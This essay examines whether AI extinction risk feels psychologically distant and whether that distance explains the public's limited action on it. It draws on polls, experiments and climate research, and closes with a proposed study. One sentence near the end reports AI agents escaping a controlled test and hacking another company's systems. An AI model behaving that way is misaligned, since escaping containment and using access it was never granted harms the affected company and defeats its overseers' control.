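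Other writers name barriers that are easy to confuse with distance. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. They discuss several reasons, including that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal reference point for extinction. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, says that people tend to believe what they can see. Nobody can see extinction until it is too late, but everyone has heard false predictions of the end of the world.

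Only some of these barriers, such as exponential growth bias, make the danger feel far away. If an AI ability starts at one unit and doubles every year, it will reach 1,000 units in about ten years. Someone who sees it gain one unit in the first year and expects the same gain every year will think it needs 999 years. Avoiding thoughts of death is different, because a closer threat could make people avoid the subject more. The table shows what each explanation implies about a message that gives an early date for catastrophe. It includes powerlessness, which also came up in the climate experiments.

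| Why people might not respond | Likely effect of an early date |
|---|---|
| The danger feels far away | More action |
| They expect AI to improve at a steady pace | More action, if they believe the date |
| They avoid thinking about death | More avoidance |
| They can't connect extinction with their own lives | Little, unless the message also makes the connection |
| They have heard failed doomsday predictions before | More disbelief |
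| They think nothing they do will help | Little, or more despair |

These predictions follow from the explanations, but researchers have tested few of them for AI. It matters which barrier someone has in mind, because a campaigner who treats every barrier as "distance" will expect an early date to help in every case.

### Concern, priority and action

Polls from September and October 2026 show that most Americans worry about harm from AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 percent of Americans are very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent are somewhat concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

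The table adds results from two other polls. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes one by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes the other, by Reuters and the polling company Ipsos.

| Question, in short | Answer | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Could future AI threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac |
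| How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | AP-NORC |
| Would slowing AI down be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad | Reuters/Ipsos |
| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac |
| Which matters more, safe development or a lead over other countries? | 73% safety, 23% the lead | Reuters/Ipsos |

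These results are hard to reconcile with the idea of an indifferent public. Noah Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, cites a figure of 72 percent for adults who worry little or not at all about AI risks. Nearly the same share now say they are concerned about human survival. The questions differ, so opinion may have changed less than it appears, but recent American polls don't show the widespread lack of worry that explanations based on the 72 percent figure try to account for.

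The wording of the polls probably makes people look somewhat more alarmed than they are. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could" cause it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and only 33 percent chose autonomous AI. Supporting safety standards for companies also requires almost no sacrifice from respondents. A harder test, like Fesenfeld and Rinscheid's questions about meat and petrol cars, would ask people whether they would give up a chatbot they use every day.

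Concern about AI has not made it a leading political priority. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest in a Gallup poll before the November elections. An AP-NORC survey also placed the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026).

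Distance could be one reason for this ranking, but it isn't needed to explain it. A voter who worries about ten things can rank only one first, and most people will rank the rent first. Even people who expected an AI catastrophe within ten years would probably rank the economy and healthcare above AI if they thought their vote could lower prices but not stop the catastrophe.

Whether Americans act complacently about AI risk depends on what counts as action. Climate researchers usually count support for a policy, and by that standard most Americans are already acting on AI. If action means writing to a politician, giving money or changing one's vote, the figures above don't show how common it is. The closest evidence is a separate poll, also reported by EconoTimes, in which 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their own community. That suggests people object to AI when it is built near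 them, but a data centre also brings noise, and people can oppose one without having thought about rogue AI.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to AI. The threat was concrete and close to home for him: he could "just see" self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock. He also said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He is close to the risk and worried about it but still not moved to act, and a campaign to make AI feel nearer would not change that. One interview can't show how common this attitude is.

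### How distant AI risk feels

The distance explanation holds only if people see AI risk as distant. There is some evidence that they do, though most of it is about AI in general, not catastrophe.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports a survey of 1,026 Swedes on whether and when they expected major AI developments, including uncontrollable superintelligence. They generally thought transformative developments unlikely, which the researchers worried could lead to too little investment in long-term safety. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later. So teaching people about AI won't necessarily make the danger feel nearer, though people can misjudge how much they know. The researchers also noted that nobody knows how informed or reliable such guesses are.

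People can think an event unlikely and still be very concerned about it. Most homeowners, for example, think a fire unlikely this year but still buy insurance. The Swedish and American results may therefore reflect similar attitudes, even though they seem to conflict.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on social distance. In October 2025, the researchers asked 2,519 American adults how risky and how beneficial AI would be for three targets. The table gives the share who chose one of the top two of five answers.

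| AI's effect on | High risk | High benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 48.6% | 25.5% |
| The average American | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| You personally | 24.1% | 25.3% |

People rated the risk to themselves well below the risk to society. It is fairer to compare the risk to themselves with the risk to the average American, because AI could damage a society, for instance by flooding an election with fake videos, without much harming most of its members. On a scale from 1 to 5, their answers average about 3.2 for the average American and 2.8 for themselves, a gap of a little under 0.4 standard deviations.

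This gap probably does not reflect distance, because the benefits column shows that people expected AI to benefit them about as much as it would benefit the average American. If AI felt like something that mainly happens to other people, they should have expected smaller benefits for themselves too. Optimism about their own risks would explain both columns better than a sense that AI is far away.

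American workers answer similarly about jobs. In a survey of more than 1,500 of them, 24 percent called AI a direct threat to their own career and 42 percent called it a threat to jobs more broadly, according to EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*. As with floods, a person can be right that the threat exists more broadly but doesn't directly affect them.

Human extinction would kill everyone, wherever they live. Anyone who thinks this through therefore has little reason to see it as distant in place or as something that happens only to other people, which leaves two of the four dimensions of distance, time and likelihood. This limits how far the climate research applies to extinction, because messages meant to make climate change feel close have mostly relied on place, for example by describing a flood nearby, and extinction would happen everywhere at once.

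People can also judge a danger to be near in time but unlikely, or the reverse. Evan Hubinger, then a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at more than 10 percent within the next decade, Reuters reported. Someone who believed the chance was about 10 percent would see the danger as fairly near in time but still unlikely. Another person might be certain that AI will destroy humanity, but not for two centuries. As with climate change, a distance score averaged across dimensions could hide the difference between them.

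The distance explanation also requires that people who feel farther from AI catastrophe be less concerned and do less. No published study appears to have measured this correlation. Age differences in American polls are weak evidence for it. Adults under 30 were more concerned than those over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, and in the Wisconsin survey, 57.4 percent of those aged 18 to 25 saw a high risk to society, compared with 44.1 percent of those aged 65 and over. Young people will live through more of the future, which is how Volland explained a similar pattern in British energy saving. But they also use AI differently and have more of their careers ahead of them, so age is a poor substitute for asking people how distant the danger feels.

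### Telling people that AI will take jobs sooner

The closest experimental test concerns unemployment. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" able to replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses, to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group received no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally didn't increase concern about job loss. They also didn't raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

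Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that had read a forecast were, taken together, more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. If distance alone explained complacency, nearer dates should have raised worry more. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

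Unlike the essay on superintelligence, this study drew explicitly on construal level theory. It is also the best reason to doubt that an alarming date will mobilise people. It is weaker evidence on whether feeling near to a threat makes people act, because the dates barely shifted participants' estimates of when jobs would disappear. Menon and Zhang called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". In effect the manipulation failed, as the rainfall videos in Perth had.

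The experiment could also have missed a small effect. With about 610 people in each group, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. Suppose an early date made job losses feel 0.2 standard deviations closer, and that distance affected action as strongly as the whole climate correlation of -.24 would allow. Policy support would then rise by

0.2 × 0.24 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations

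and the experiment would have had about a 14 percent chance of detecting it.

Unemployment also differs from extinction as a risk. People know what losing a job is like, and they may fear it less if they trust their own skills or expect AI to create other work. People given a date for human extinction would raise different objections, mainly that it won't happen.

### Headlines, a public talk and vivid stories

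No published experiment appears to have varied only how distant an AI catastrophe feels. The largest experiments on warnings of catastrophe, reported by Hoes and Gilardi (2025) in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as biased algorithms, misinformation and job losses.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

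Participants thought that the immediate harms were more likely than the existential ones over the next ten years, and that AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms. This held in every group, including the one that had just read about extinction. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is strange, since human extinction would be far worse than a biased hiring program. Perhaps few people had extinction clearly in mind when they answered, or they gave high scores to anything that sounded bad.

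The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. There was no consistent sign that they distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Stray results like this are to be expected, because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all 69 effects were zero, ordinary significance tests would flag three or four, so the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

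The ratings do not prove that near harms matter more to people than distant ones, because the harms differed in much more than distance. Unlike algorithmic bias, an AI takeover has never happened, is hard to imagine, and would be total. Comparing a flood in Bristol with a drought in Kenya has the same flaw, though those two disasters differ less. A low rating for "within the next ten years" is also ambiguous, because the person who gave it might expect a catastrophe in thirty years or never.

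Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development. The main article focuses on beliefs about capability, likelihood and impact, so it can't show whether nearness leads people to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues compared how well different messages might mobilise people. Among 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst, according to the summary in the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*. This can help campaigners choose a topic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because parents can care more about their children than about humanity in general even when a threat feels distant.

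*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the largest change in opinion, in a survey of the audience at a public book event at Harvard that included a talk and a two-sided conversation. Before the event, the median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, was 50 percent. Afterwards it was 70 percent, and 96 percent of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

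The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about AI and extinction, and their starting estimate was already very high. Some may have meant "I have no idea" by 50 percent. The survey also seems to have had only about 90 respondents, judging by the correlation it reports between changes in people's estimates and changes in their confidence (.29, with a p-value of .006). There was no control group, so the survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from a wish to agree with the speaker.

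Even if the talk did cause the whole change, calling it a reduction in psychological distance adds little to saying that the speaker persuaded the listeners. Likelihood is one of the four dimensions of distance, so anyone who comes to think a catastrophe more likely is by definition less distant from it.

Wilson's pilot study has similar limits. After reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52 percent of participants said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 percent said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. People who have just read an article meant to alarm them may overstate how much it changed their minds.

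*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a better-controlled experiment, led by Tabi Ward, that bears on the claim about abstract thinking. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read a story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes or chatbots that cause harm. Half the stories followed a single victim and the others gave statistics. Both kinds raised concern, but the stories about one person raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

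The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. The others came from real news reports. If distance were the main obstacle, the nerve agent story should have been at a disadvantage. A risk can evidently be vivid even when it is unlikely and in the future, so campaigners may be able to make catastrophe concrete without claiming that it is close. But the study measured concern, and the climate research gives many reasons not to assume that concern will lead to action.

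### What carries over from climate change

Climate change has been studied far more than AI risk, and the evidence there gives the distance explanation only modest support. The pooled correlation is -.24, the pooled effect of near messages is .03, and Calderon and colleagues found little support for the underlying theory. Climate research therefore hasn't shown that near messages work, so it doesn't justify recommending them for AI risk.

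AI could be an even harder case. People can help limit climate change by insulating the loft or taking the train, but for most people, acting on AI catastrophe means supporting a law, writing to a politician, giving money or voting. In the American climate experiments pooled by Rode and colleagues, messages changed policy support less than other attitudes, and hardly at all. Support for AI safety standards is already at 86 percent, so a campaign that won over a quarter of everyone else would add only 3.5 points.

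Messages that present climate change as near can also cite real events that readers can check, such as a river flooding last winter. A message that AI will escape human control in 2030 relies on a forecast that many experts dispute. If readers don't believe the date, the message won't make the danger feel closer, and if the date passes without the predicted event, they may trust the next warning less.

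Events may partly solve this problem. Reuters reported that over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and hacked another company's systems. Campaigners can now describe a real, though limited, loss of control. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since the polls began asking in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so chance could explain the rise.

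There are also good reasons not to dismiss the distance explanation for AI. Most people already think climate change has begun, so near messages have little left to tell them. Where people rate its distance at 2.2 out of 5 on average, even a perfect campaign would raise action by only about 0.32 standard deviations. An AI catastrophe may feel much farther away. Suppose people rated its distance at 3.5 on the same scale, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the whole climate correlation were cause and effect and applied equally to AI, persuading everyone to answer 1 would raise action by

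(3.5 - 1) / 1.0 × 0.24 = 0.60 standard deviations

The AI figures are invented, since nobody has published such a scale for AI catastrophe. They show only that an effect of the same strength could matter nearly twice as much when people see the risk as more distant to begin with. In practice, much of the extra distance would probably be doubt about whether a catastrophe will happen, which campaigners would have to overcome with evidence.

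Opinions about AI may also be easier to change. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and describe AI as not yet strongly polarising in advanced democracies. Eom and colleagues found that about 85 percent of both Democrats and Republicans saw at least some risk to society from AI. At the Harvard event, people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most.

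That opportunity may be disappearing. By October 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Menon and Zhang had already found in 2024 that beliefs about automation were hard to change, so people can make up their minds about an issue before it divides the parties.

The last argument against dismissing the distance explanation is that an experiment can't rule out a cause it barely changed. Menon and Zhang's experiment, like many of the climate ones, barely changed how distant the threat seemed. A charity deciding how to spend its money this year should still give weight to these failures, because it can only use messages that exist, but they are much weaker evidence about why people are slow to act.

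The climate findings are therefore a reason to test messages that present AI risk as near before paying to use them widely. They can't show that distance is irrelevant to how people respond to AI, since they haven't shown that even for climate change.

### A study that could decide it

A cheap way to start would be to add questions about distance to a large poll on AI, though existing climate questions would need changing. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a climate experiment, measured distance partly by asking whether people were uncertain what the effects of climate change would be in 2050. That wording would fail badly for AI, because a researcher who has no idea what superintelligence would do may be terrified for that very reason. Another item was the statement that climate change would "mostly affect people I do not know", which is true of any global disaster.

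A better poll would separately measure whether people think an AI catastrophe will happen, when they think it might happen if it does, and how close it feels. It would also measure trust, fear, whether people think they can influence the outcome, and what they have done about the risk. If the link between felt closeness and action disappeared among people with the same beliefs about likelihood, distance would explain little beyond what disbelief already does.

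A poll can't establish cause and effect, so an experiment would have to follow. The main difficulty is making the danger seem closer without changing the danger itself or making the message less believable. The timeline task from the climate experiments is one way to do this. Everyone would read the same scenario with the same date, say 2035, and mark that year on a line. For some people the line would run from 2026 to 2126, which makes 2035 look near, and for others from 2026 to 2040, which makes it look far off.

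The task in Soliman and colleagues' climate version changed felt distance by only 0.36 standard deviations. The personalised stories in *The As-If Machine* changed it by 0.80 or more compared with writing about an unrelated topic, and they worked about as well for people who disliked AI as for others. This matters because the people most worried about AI might have resisted a message that AI helped to write. But stories change more than distance. To isolate the effect of distance, both groups would have to write a story about the same catastrophe, differing only in how close it is to the writer. The difference between the groups would probably be smaller than 0.80.

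The number of participants needed depends heavily on how far the method changes felt distance. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, each of two groups needs about

15.7 / (change in felt distance × effect of distance on action)²

people. The table uses the climate correlation, first as if all of it were causal (0.24) and then as if half were (0.12).

| Change in felt distance | Effect of a full standard deviation on action | People needed in total |
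|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.24 | 4,200 |
| 0.36 | 0.12 | 16,800 |
| 0.80 | 0.24 | 850 |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 3,400 |

Half of each group should also receive a specific way to act, such as the name of their representative and a short draft letter. If nearness helped only those people, powerlessness would be part of the explanation, and warnings without advice would be a waste of money. The main outcome should be an action, such as sending the letter or giving away part of their payment. A month later, the researchers could ask participants to rank AI against other political issues, since the public's response to AI looks weakest in how much priority people give it.

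Suppose the experiment had 3,400 participants and made the catastrophe feel 0.80 standard deviations closer. If action didn't differ between the near and far groups, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about -0.07 to 0.07. That would rule out the increase of roughly 0.10 expected if even half the climate correlation were causal and applied to AI. If action did rise, the researchers would still need to check that the near group hadn't acted more because it was more frightened or more convinced that the catastrophe would happen. If the catastrophe felt no closer to the near group than to the far group, the experiment, like many others, would have tested a message but not whether psychological distance affects action.
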